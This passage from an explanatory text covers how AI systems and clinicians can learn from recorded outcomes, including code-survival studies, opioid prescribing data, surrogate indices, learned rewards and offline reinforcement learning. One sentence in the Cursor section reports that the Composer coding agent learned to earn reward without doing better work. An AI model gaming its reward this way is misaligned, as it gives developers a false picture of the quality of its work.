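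The second result may depend on how the researchers measured it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of a survival analysis on 854,139 lines from 215 projects. They also repeated Xia and Miller's design on their data. They again found no overall difference within projects, but the result on corrections depended on how they classified the changes. For example, one commit restyled 128 lines written by the agent Devin. Its message begins with "fix", so a keyword rule counts it as a correction, but two of three language models classified it as tidying. After adjusting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that corrections made up about a quarter of the changes to agents' code and about a quarter of those to human code. Xia and Miller did check their classifier, which agreed closely with one author's labels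 on 100 commits, so the disagreement is unresolved.

The same commit also shows why counting lines can mislead, since one person made one decision but a naive analysis treats it as 128 separate events. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 did, which is no more than they got after shuffling the labels. The remaining uncertainty is large, because within projects the data could have revealed only a difference of roughly threefold or more.

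The choice of what to count also matters. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study of the same 215 projects, agents' lines lasted longer than human lines when each pull request counted equally. (A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it enters the project.) Code that lasts is not necessarily good, since it may go unedited only because the file is unused.

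### What two weeks of follow-up can show

In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers matched developers' accounts to AI tool logs by company login, and to job titles by name and email, which worked for about 91% of current employees.

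Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The proportion that reversed an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reversals would have jumped if half the new code had broken something important. But it is weak evidence about ordinary defects. If defects surface at a steady rate and half appear within 90 days, only about 10% appear within 14. Suppose AI increased the number of faulty changes from 10 in every 100 to 15. The number discovered within 14 days would rise only from about 1.0 to 1.5 per 100. The study could not have reliably detected this 0.5-point increase, because even the 0.6-point difference in its own 14-day comparison was indistinguishable from zero.

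Other changes at the company make the short window harder to interpret. The proportion of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so some defects may take longer to find. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have finally had time to fix old bugs, or they may have been fixing new bugs in AI-written code. He and colleagues couldn't tell which without the company's issue tracker, and they say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The SZZ methods could help if the company ran them on its own history a year or two later.

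### Returning outcomes to emergency doctors

Hospitals can make the same connection for clinicians who never learn what happened to their patients. At Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, emergency doctors used to keep handwritten lists in their pockets, and some gave older patients the doctors' own phone numbers. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* (Strauss, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) describes LOOP (Linking Outcomes Of Patients), a system built to replace the lists.

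The team chose three outcomes with help from a survey of 24 doctors: death in the hospital, a move to a higher level of care within 24 hours of leaving the emergency department, and a return to the department within 72 hours of discharge. Every day, a program extracts new records, labels these events and uses timestamps and other fields to work out which clinician treated each patient. A doctor and an analyst checked the program against patients' charts. Clinicians can then see all their recent patients, including those who did well, whereas under the old system they heard mostly bad news.

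Twelve emergency physicians tried LOOP for at least half an hour each. Their rating of how easy it was to find outcomes rose from "not easy" to "very easy", and their confidence in their estimates rose similarly. The test did not measure whether they made better decisions afterward.

The choice of outcomes also limits what clinicians can learn. The man with chest pain collapsed at the edge of the 72-hour window and went to a different hospital, so a system that uses one hospital group's records would probably show his case as uneventful. A death in the hospital doesn't mean the emergency doctor made a mistake, since some patients die despite excellent care.

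### From a first opioid prescription to long-term use

Linked records can also reveal harm that no single doctor could notice. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used records from Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people, to study emergency patients who had not had an opioid prescription in the previous six months. Within each hospital, they compared doctors who often prescribed opioids with those who rarely did. The frequent prescribers prescribed them to 24.1% of patients and the infrequent prescribers to 7.3%, although the patients had similar diagnoses and characteristics.

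Patients who had seen a frequent prescriber had 30% higher odds of receiving at least six months' supply of opioids during the next year. Emergency patients don't usually choose their doctor, so this resembles the comparison between lenient and strict judges, though nobody assigned the patients at random.

*Opioid Prescription Patterns for Discharged Patients from the Emergency Department* cites an estimate of one additional long-term opioid user for every 48 patients newly prescribed opioids in the emergency department, but notes that the underlying study can't prove causation. At that rate, the 168 additional prescriptions that frequent prescribers write per 1,000 patients would produce three or four more long-term users. A doctor who sees those patients only once would have no way to notice the increase.

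A clone of these doctors would have no way to detect this either. If the two groups saw equal numbers of patients, it would prescribe opioids to about 16% of them, halfway between the two groups' rates. More than three-quarters of the prescriptions in its training data would come from the frequent prescribers.

Jani, Yimer and colleagues (2020), in *Time trends and prescribing patterns of opioid drugs in UK primary care*, followed 1,968,742 adults without cancer who started opioids between 2006 and 2017. They counted patients as new users after 24 months without an opioid. They defined long-term use as three prescriptions within 90 days, or one lasting at least 90 days, during the first year, excluding the first 30 days because short treatment of acute pain is normal. Of these patients, 14.6% became long-term users. After adjusting for differences between patients, 3.5% of prescribers and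 25.6% of practices still had more long-term users than average.

The 14.6% figure is not directly comparable with the American one because the patients differed and three prescriptions in 90 days is a much easier threshold to meet than six months' supply. The British database also omits opioids from hospitals, drug treatment centers and pharmacies that sell them without a prescription, so some patients counted as new users weren't new.

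These labels would be a poor reward on their own. A model trained only to prevent long-term use could succeed by never prescribing opioids, so the log would also need a label for whether the patient's pain got better.

### Privacy limits

Joining two databases makes the people in them easier to identify. An admission date, a diagnosis and a town may each be harmless, but together they can identify a person even without a name. Strauss and colleagues therefore processed their records in a computing environment that met American health-privacy rules. Jani and colleagues worked with anonymized records and needed approval from an independent committee.

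A common way to protect privacy is to separate the people who match records from those who study them. A linking office receives names and birth dates but no medical details. It gives each person a random code, and the researchers receive the codes and medical details but no names. Alternatively, two hospitals can scramble the names with the same secret formula and compare the results. With ordinary scrambling, a single spelling error produces a completely different result, so the match fails. Some encodings tolerate small errors, but some of these have proved easier to unscramble.

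Every such protection reduces the number of records that can be matched. People and institutions can refuse to take part, and only about one in five UK practices contributes to the database that Jani and colleagues used. If those who take part differ from the rest, their outcomes will differ too. For software, the concern is usually trade secrets. König and colleagues used models that run on a company's own machines, partly so that the company never has to send its code elsewhere.

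### Predicting a late outcome from early signs

Some outcomes take too long to wait for. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of HIV treatment, where doctors measure the amount of virus and the number of immune cells long before they know how long a patient will live. In a 2019 working paper, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome, which they called a *surrogate index*.

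The method needs an older dataset that contains both the early measures $S$ and the late outcome $Y$. Researchers use it to estimate the average late outcome for people with given early measures and background characteristics $X$:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x].$$

In the new dataset, where the late outcome hasn't happened yet, they calculate $\mu$ for each person and compare the averages for those who received different treatments. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions:

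- Within groups of similar people, the choice of treatment in the new data has nothing to do with how they would have fared. A randomized experiment ensures this.
- The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures, so that knowing the treatment adds nothing once the early measures are known. This is called *surrogacy*.
- The early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the old and new data.

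Surrogacy is usually the hardest assumption to believe. Suppose a company wants to know how many commits from a new AI tool will have a serious defect within a year, but has only the first month's complaints. In its old records, 40% of commits with an early complaint later had a serious defect, compared with 5% of the others. Early complaints follow 20% of programmers' commits and 10% of the tool's. The index therefore predicts serious defects in $0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 12\%$ of the programmers' commits and 8.5% of the tool's.

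But the tool may write code that runs smoothly at first and later fails in rare situations. If 12% of its commits without an early complaint turn out to have a serious defect, its true rate is $0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 12\% = 14.8\%$, which is worse than the programmers' rate. The company can't learn this from the first month's data, however many commits it has. It has to wait to see how at least a sample of them turn out.

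*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index, a prediction that combines early measures, with actual revenue after 18 months. From the second month on, estimates of the treatment's effect based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that maximized revenue over only the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing policy. So a prediction that combines early measures can work where maximizing one of them doesn't. This result comes from one business, though, and applying it to code or medicine would require a similar check.

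Companies often use a simpler method called the "autosurrogate", described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from industry. They take the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as their estimate of the long-run effect. This leaves out every other early measure that could have indicated that the effect would fade.

### Training on what users keep

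Companies that run their own AI products can skip much of the record linkage because they see both what the model did and how users responded. Cursor's code editor, for example, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning on the record of which suggestions people accept or reject. The version released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

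Even this simple label requires a time window. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of the same idea, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds or starts editing something else. The system may therefore record a rejection while a programmer is still reading a difficult suggestion.

A user who accepts code is giving an immediate opinion, much as a senior colleague does when grading work. Whether the code stays in place is closer to an outcome. In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. According to daily.dev's summary, the company turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a newly trained version as often as every five hours. Composer's edits then stayed in place 2.28% more often, and follow-up messages showing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. The model also learned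 ways to earn reward without doing better work, a common problem in reinforcement learning.

According to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, Cursor wants a fast cycle so that the training data come mostly from the current version of the model. But a reward available within five hours can't reflect a defect that takes 90 days to surface. To include such defects, the company would have to record each edit, wait for the bug fixes, trace them back to the edits, and train on months-old decisions by a model it no longer uses.

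## What can be done when no record holds the outcome?

Some outcomes aren't in any database. Nobody inspected the cups that the dishwashing robot washed, and nobody can look up how the man with chest pain would have fared after a night in the hospital. A developer can collect a small number of human judgments and extend them to the rest of the log, or let a model act, in the world or in a simulator, and record what happens.

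### Learning a reward from a few good examples

Suppose a lab has 200 recordings of skilled operators using a robot arm to fit a block into a slot. It also has 8,000 recordings of unknown quality, left over from trainees, old control programs and other projects. Cloning only the 200 ignores most of the data, and cloning everything copies the failures too. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, describe a method called ORIL (Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning) that uses both sets:

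1. Train a reward model to distinguish situations in the experts' recordings from situations in the unlabeled ones.
2. Use the reward model to score every step in both sets.
3. Train a policy on the scored log by offline reinforcement learning.

The reward model $R$ gives each situation $s$ a score between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim E}[-\log R(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim U}[-\log(1 - R(s))],$$

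where $E$ is the expert set and $U$ the unlabeled set. If $p_E(s)$ and $p_U(s)$ are the proportions of each set that a situation makes up, the lowest loss comes from

$$R(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s) + p_U(s)}.$$

A situation that makes up 3% of the experts' recordings and 1% of the others gets a score of 0.75.

The second term of the loss penalizes high scores for anything in the unlabeled set, although some of those recordings are successes. To correct for this, the developer estimates what proportion of the unlabeled set is as good as the experts' work. If the estimate is 20%, training subtracts 20% of the penalty that the experts' own situations would receive if they were unlabeled. The remainder estimates the penalty for the bad recordings alone. A reward model can also memorize a small expert set and score everything else zero, so the team randomly altered the images and trained it on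 only half of the unlabeled data.

On four simulated robot-arm tasks, ORIL scored 20% to 100% higher than cloning. On one, cloning everything scored 103, cloning the demonstrations alone scored 181, and ORIL scored 214. Offline reinforcement learning with the true rewards scored 312, so the learned reward recovered only part of the missing information. Doubling the log for a simulated walking robot by adding poor recordings cut the score from cloning everything by 37% but hardly changed ORIL's.

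These results depend on how the team chose its experts. The team used the true rewards to find successful recordings, called some of them demonstrations, and then hid the rewards. "Expert" therefore meant someone who had succeeded at the task, whereas in most workplaces it refers to a job title or years of experience.

### Why a reward learned from experts misses their shared errors

In the earlier example of two drugs, A is better in world 1 and B is better in world 2. Suppose a hospital treats its senior doctors as the experts, and they prescribe A to 90% of patients. The unlabeled records come from the rest of the staff, who prescribe A to 60%. The reward for prescribing A is then $0.9/(0.9+0.6) = 0.6$, and the reward for prescribing B is $0.1/(0.1+0.4) = 0.2$.

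These rewards are the same in both worlds, and a policy that maximizes them always prescribes A. In world 2, that policy cures 60% of patients, while the senior doctors cure 62% and the staff whose records the method treated as inferior cure 68%.

Recording whether each patient was cured would not fix this by itself, because the reward measures how typical a situation is of the experts. In world 2, cured patients make up 62% of the senior doctors' cases and 68% of everyone else's, so a cured patient would get a reward of 0.48 and an uncured one 0.54. ORIL avoided this problem in the robot tasks because its experts succeeded more often and the camera images showed the result.

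### Scoring a fifth of the demonstrations

People can also judge the demonstrations directly. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) point out that professional basketball teams lose the ball about 14 times a game, so a model trained on their games would copy many mistakes. They propose giving each recorded step a *confidence score*, the probability that it came from an optimal demonstrator. Several people could label the step good or bad, and the proportion who said "good" would be its score.

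Each step gets a training weight of $r/\alpha$, where $r$ is the step's score and $\alpha$ is the average score. With an average of 0.33, a step scored 0.9 gets a weight of about 2.7, and a step scored 0.1 gets about 0.3.

Scoring everything is expensive, so Wu and colleagues scored only 20% of the data and tried two ways of using the rest. The first trains a classifier to predict the missing scores. The second mixes the learner's behavior with the low-scoring behavior, in the same proportions as in the log, and trains the learner until the mixture looks like the whole log. Because the low-scoring behavior is already in the mixture, the learner has to reproduce the high-scoring behavior to match the log. The second method learned more slowly but came close to the best demonstrator on four of five simulated robots.

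In these experiments, a classifier trained on the demonstrations produced the scores, rather than human raters, and the robots practiced in a simulator during training. Adding random errors to the scores did little harm, which is encouraging if human raters make independent mistakes. But if every rater believes a bad technique is good, they will all score it highly, and the classifier will extend that mistake to the other 80% of the log.

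### Learning what to avoid

Bad examples are sometimes easier to recognize than good ones. A company with thousands of hours of driving footage may not know which drivers were safest, but it can find 50 clips of people running red lights. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses such clips to infer a safety cost for every step in a log.

They train a cost model that gives each pair of situation and action a number between 0 and 1, and add these up over a trajectory, counting later steps slightly less. Let $C_N$ be the total for a trajectory that someone marked as bad (the paper calls these *non-preferred*) and $C_U$ the total for one from the large unmarked set. The model's probability that the marked trajectory is the costlier one is

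$$\frac{e^{C_N}}{e^{C_N} + e^{C_U}},$$

and training raises this probability over many pairs. Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give 88%. A second part of the training encourages the model to represent neighboring steps of a trajectory similarly.

The policy then minimizes the usual cloning loss plus a penalty for expected future cost. The penalty increases with the estimated cost of the policy's actions relative to those in the log.

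In six simulated tasks with speed limits or hazards to avoid, the resulting policies performed well and were about as safe as one trained with the true rewards and costs. The team varied the number of bad examples in one task, and safety gradually worsened as that number fell from 50 to 5.

The method assumes that most of the unmarked trajectories accomplish the task well, because it has no other information about the task. It also assumes that they are safer on average than the marked ones. If drivers follow the car ahead too closely in both sets, comparing the sets won't teach the cost model to penalize following too closely. However, the company could mark trips because they ended in a crash rather than because of someone's opinion, and even a small set of these would bring real outcomes into training.

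### Dividing one result among many steps

A log may record one result for a whole trajectory but none for the individual steps. For example, a patient may recover after 60 treatment decisions, some of them poor. Giving all 60 the same credit would teach a model to repeat the poor ones.

One approach gives a step credit for where it leads. Yan, Schwing and Wang, in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, first train a model to recognize expert-like situations, much as ORIL does. They then clone the log with a weight on each step:

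$$W(s_i, a_i) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j \exp(\alpha R(s_{i+j})).$$

$R$ is high for expert-like situations, $\alpha$ controls how strongly they stand out, and $\gamma$ is 0.998, so a situation 100 steps later counts 82% as much as the present one. After a recording ends, the sum keeps using the recording's last situation. An ordinary-looking action gets a large weight if it led to expert-like situations. The method worked with 200 expert trajectories hidden among a million random steps, and it remained largely stable with every second step deleted. But it requires a log that contains at least some roughly expert behavior.

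Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, divides a trajectory's score by comparing similar decisions across patients. The method assumes that the score $q_i$ for trajectory $i$ is the average of unknown values $v_t$ for its $n_i$ steps, plus some noise:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t} v_t + \varepsilon_i.$$

The method also assumes that similar actions in similar situations have similar values. Suppose two patients first receive fluids. One then gets antibiotics immediately and scores 0.9, while the other waits for them and scores 0.3. Many sets of values fit these scores. If there is almost no noise and the method treats the three decisions as unrelated, it chooses the values closest to zero, which are 0.8 for fluids, 1.0 for early antibiotics and −0.2 for waiting. Fluids have the same value for both patients, so the whole difference in scores is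 attributed to the timing of the antibiotics.

The values describe an association. If the second patient waited because of a complication that the record omits, the complication's effect will look like an effect of waiting. Since both patients received fluids, we can't tell from the 0.8 whether fluids helped.

Islam tested a system that includes this step on hospital records of patients at risk of septic shock, a dangerous collapse of blood pressure caused by infection. At one hospital network, dividing the scores instead of giving every step its trajectory's score raised a measure of agreement from 0.56 to 0.79. On records from a tutoring program with only ten decisions per student, dividing the scores made almost no difference. These figures appear to measure agreement with recorded actions, so they don't show that patients would do better. In one case the system recommended treatment seven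 hours before the doctors began it, but the record can't show whether treating the patient then would have been a great improvement or unnecessary.

### From asking the expert to trying the alternatives

DAgger, a method from 2010, was an early way to collect new data by letting a learner act. An expert corrects the clone in the situations it gets into. But the method uses the consequences of the clone's actions only to determine which situations the expert is asked about next, and an expert has to be available throughout training.

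A newer method tries out actions and records their consequences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start with step-by-step expert records for language agents. For each situation an expert faced, they have the model propose several other actions, then carry out each one and save what the computer shows next. For example, an agent learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and get an error message. For a set of household tasks, they tried eight alternatives at each of 21,031 recorded steps, which made 189,279 examples including the expert's actions.

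They use these examples in two ways. In *implicit world modeling*, the model learns to predict the next situation $s'$ from the present one and the action, by minimizing

$$L = -\sum \log p(s' \mid s, a).$$

The model is then trained with ordinary behavioral cloning. Both stages train the same parameters, so what the model learned about consequences can influence its choice of actions.

In *self-reflection*, the model is given the expert's action, a few alternatives and the result of each, and writes why the expert's action was better. Suppose a customer wants a shirt for under $20, and the expert clicks on a blue one for $15. The model tries a red one, which turns out to cost $30, and writes that it exceeds the budget. The model is then trained to produce this explanation followed by the expert's action.

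The team tested three small models in eight environments. The results for the largest, which has 8 billion parameters, were as follows:

| Environment | Cloning | Predicting consequences | Explaining the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
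| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| SearchQA (questions that need web searches) | 41.0% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (copies of realistic websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

(The SearchQA figures are F1 scores. The others are success rates.)

Both methods beat cloning in every environment with all three models, using no more training steps for the final policy. In WebShop, training on an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat cloning on the full set. On WebArena, the advantage also held for a 70-billion-parameter model. After further training with reinforcement learning in three environments, the models that had started with either method outperformed those that had started with cloning.

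Another comparison suggests that seeing the consequences matters. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate in WebShop fell to 25.0%, far below plain cloning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model invented facts to support its reasons and then learned from them. That version lacked both the alternatives and their results, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A third version, which used the alternatives only as examples of what not to prefer, reached 53.1% before its training collapsed.

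### What the next screen leaves out

Early experience adds information about the next situation, which may not reveal whether the task will succeed. An agent that books a flight for the wrong day sees much the same confirmation page as one that books the right flight. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar problem with online forms, which can accept a submission without indicating whether each field was correct.

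Self-reflection also depends on the expert being right, because the model must justify the expert's action whatever the results show. Suppose a simulator let a model try drug B in world 2, and the simulated patient recovered faster. The model would still have to write a case for drug A, and training would teach it to repeat that case. With predicting consequences, the model could learn in the first stage that B works better. But the second stage trains it to imitate the doctors, so it would still usually prescribe A.

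This was a small problem in the experiments because the demonstrations were mostly good. Those for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld were optimal, and those for the two web environments were successful, though sometimes roundabout. Language models helped generate those for the other four environments. Even so, self-reflection produced smaller gains when the model compared many alternatives at once. One reason the team gives is that some of the alternatives would also have led to success, so the model was explaining why a good action was worse.

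### Testing human motions on a simulated robot

A simulator can supply an actual outcome if someone specifies what counts as success. *Imitating What Works* (Zhai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that learn from videos of people. A person can turn a door handle with a grip that would leave a robot's arm stuck halfway, so a motion that worked in the video may be a bad one for the robot to copy.

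Their method has three steps:

1. Track how the object moves in each video.
2. In a simulator, have the robot take hold of the object in eight different ways and attempt the same motion each time. Record which attempts succeed, and discard the motion if all eight fail.
3. Train a model on the remaining motions, and also train it to predict which grips will work.

The team recorded 50 videos for each of four tasks and trained on 35 of them. A real robot then attempted each task 20 times:

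| | Moving a bottle | Pouring | Stirring | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without discarding failed motions | 6 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| With a randomly chosen grip | 5 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Full method | 16 | 13 | 20 | 12 |

The improvement in moving a bottle is too large to be luck, but pouring changed by only one success, which is too few to show an effect. The simulator rejected only three to six of the 50 motions for each task, mostly because the tracking software had lost the object. The simulator check therefore mainly removed measurement errors, and the choice of grip made a more consistent difference.

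The simulator defines success narrowly. The object sticks to the gripper as soon as the gripper reaches the right position, so the test can't detect a grip that slips. A pour succeeds if the can tilts far enough in the right direction and ends near the target position, whether or not any liquid would land in the bowl. The test can still expose a shared error. If everyone in the videos used a motion that the robot couldn't perform, all eight attempts would fail, however many people had demonstrated it.

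### The price of trying things

Early experience requires the agent to try several actions from the same starting point, which is easy in a text game or a simulator that can save its state. Without a saved state, the agent has to repeat the earlier steps each time. In a ten-step task with eight alternatives at each step, testing all 80 alternatives would then take 440 actions.

On a live website, some of those actions would also place orders, send messages or delete files. Zhang and colleagues note that most real environments for language agents lack reliable simulators and a standard way to reset them. A company could train an agent on a copy of its website, but the copy wouldn't show whether a real customer later returned the shirt.

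Simulated trials are easy to run and hurt nobody, so the main danger is that the simulator is wrong. If grips never slip in the simulator, a policy trained on its results will learn to rely on grips that may slip in reality. Zhai and colleagues could check for this by running the real robot 20 times per task, which would take some time and might mean dropping a few bottles.

Classroom trials take longer but carry modest risks. Islam tested a learned tutoring policy in a university probability course. The tutor let students choose how to work on each problem and intervened only when their choice differed from the policy's. These students scored higher on the final test than students whose tutor didn't adapt to them. The test measured a real outcome within the course, and with a poor policy the students would have learned somewhat less.

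A hospital can't restore a patient to yesterday's condition and try another drug. The closest substitute is to assign treatments at random to similar patients, which is ethical only when doctors are unsure which treatment is better and the patients agree. Small differences also take many patients to detect. About 100 outcomes per drug were enough to detect the 20-point difference between drugs A and B, but a two-point difference would take about 10,000 per drug. A simulated patient would take fewer resources, but engineers would have to build it from the same records, which contain no evidence about treatments the doctors never gave.

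A hospital could instead run a model silently alongside its doctors and compare their decisions. This is safe, but whenever the two disagree, the patient's outcome reflects the doctor's choice.

Testing a maneuver on the road can kill people who never agreed to take part, and serious failures are rare enough that a trial can miss them. If a maneuver causes a crash once in 100,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance of seeing no crash in the first 10,000. Engineers would need about 300,000 attempts without a crash to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. They can stage dangerous situations in a simulator as often as they like, but the results are only useful if the simulated drivers react as real ones would. A human driver ready to take the wheel makes real trials safer, but when the driver intervenes, nobody learns for certain whether the car would have crashed.

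## What can offline reinforcement learning do once outcomes are recorded?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log that includes rewards, without letting the policy act during training. Filtered cloning also uses recorded results, but it keeps or discards whole trajectories. Most offline reinforcement learning instead estimates how good each action was, so it can combine the good part of a failed attempt with the good part of a successful one.

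Offline reinforcement learning can work far better than copying the recorded actions on simulated robots. The case for it is weaker in medicine, because hospital records often include the outcome but leave out the doctor's reasons.

### The value of an action

The *value* of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing well from then on. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

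$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number such as 0.99 that makes later rewards count slightly less. *Q-learning* starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly replaces the left side with the right side, using the rewards and next situations in the log. Each replacement is called a *Bellman update*.

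Suppose a log has 20 episodes. Ten go from A to B and then left, for a reward of 0. The other ten go from C to B and then right, for a reward of 1. Three methods learn from this log, and each then has to start from A:

| Method | At A | At B | Reward from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Goes to B | Left half the time, right half the time | 0.5 |
| Filtered cloning | Has no data | Goes right | Depends on a guess |
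| Value learning | Goes to B | Goes right | 1 |

With $\gamma = 1$ and all values starting at 0, the first round of updates assigns a value of 1 to going right at B and 0 to going left. The second round assigns a value of $0 + \max(0, 1) = 1$ to going from A to B. None of the ten logged episodes that started at A earned a reward, so averaging their results would have given 0. The updates instead join the step from A to B with the rewarded step from B in other episodes. Researchers call this joining of partial trajectories *stitching*.

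Stitching assumes that B is the same situation however someone reached it. Suppose A and C are two hospital wards, and "right" means giving a drug to which every patient from ward A is allergic. The ten doctors who went left were then correct, and if the log omits the allergy, the value of 1 is badly wrong.

### Values for actions nobody took

A neural network produces a value for every action, including actions nobody in the log took. Suppose a situation has ten possible actions, all truly worth 0.5, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The Bellman update uses the highest estimate, which will average about 0.81. The error then spreads to earlier situations, just as the value of 1 spread from B to A. A robot that could practice would try the overrated action, get less than it expected and correct the estimate, but a robot learning only from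 a fixed log can't try the action.

The danger depends on how well the log covers what the best policy would do. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) measures this coverage with $C^*$. For each pair of situation and action, it divides how often the best policy would produce the pair by how often the log contains it, and $C^*$ is the largest of these ratios. In world 2 of the infection example, the best policy always prescribes drug B and the doctors prescribe it to 10% of patients, so $C^* = 10$. If no doctor had ever prescribed B, $C^*$ would be infinite, and the records would contain no evidence about whether B works.

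*Conservative Q-learning*, which Aviral Kumar and three colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of actions that are rare or missing in the log. In a common version, training minimizes

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right],$$

where $D$ is the log, $\mu$ is the experts' policy, $y$ is the right side of the Bellman equation, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. The logarithm pushes high values down. The term after it pushes the values of recorded actions back up, and an action missing from the log gets no such push.

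For an action that does appear in the log, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\mu(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $p(a)$ is $e^{Q(s,a)}$ divided by the sum of $e^Q$ over all actions. In world 2, with a reward of 1 for each cure, $y$ is 0.6 for drug A and 0.8 for drug B. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the learned values are 0.605 and 0.756, so the policy correctly prefers B. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they are 0.639 and 0.448, and the policy prescribes A like the doctors. The preference switches at about $\alpha = 0.045$.

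Too much caution can therefore preserve a shared error even when the log contains the outcomes that would correct it. A larger log doesn't help if $\alpha$ stays the same, because this penalty depends on the proportion of doctors who chose B, not the number of patients who received it. The 2022 paper analyzes a different penalty, which is subtracted from the reward and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. With enough patients, that penalty would let the policy switch to B.

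*Implicit Q-learning*, by Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine, avoids estimating unrecorded actions during training. It gives each situation a value $V(s)$ by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\right| \left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)^2\right],$$

and then trains $Q(s,a)$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If $\tau$ is 0.5, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action.

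In the example with two routes, $\tau = 0.9$ gives $V(B) = 0.9$, so going from A to B is also worth 0.9. Cloning then produces the final policy, weighting each decision by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$. With $\beta = 3$, going right at B counts 20 times as much as going left, so the policy goes right about 95% of the time. The decision to go from A to B keeps a weight of 1, even though every episode containing it failed. If only a tenth of the episodes at B had gone right, the policy would go right 69% of the time with the same settings.

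### When does value learning beat cloning?

Kumar and colleagues compare the two approaches on tasks where the total reward is at most 1, such as tasks that a robot either completes or doesn't. Let $H$ be the length of the task, $|S|$ the number of possible situations and $N$ the number of recorded steps. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, they prove that cloning falls short of the best policy by at most

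$$(C^* - 1)H + \frac{|S|H}{N},$$

and that value learning with their penalty falls short by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}.$$

The first term for cloning doesn't shrink as the log grows, so more records never help the clone in world 2. The bound for value learning shrinks with more records, although value learning needs more of them when coverage is poor. If every record shows perfect behavior, $C^* = 1$, and no method is guaranteed to beat cloning unless the task has further structure.

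Value learning can have an advantage over cloning when a task has only a few critical moments. For example, a robot can approach an object along many paths, but it has to be precise when it closes its gripper. Value learning can use rewards to learn that most differences between the paths don't matter, while cloning tries to reproduce them all. Value learning loses this advantage when any wrong step is fatal, as at the edge of a cliff.

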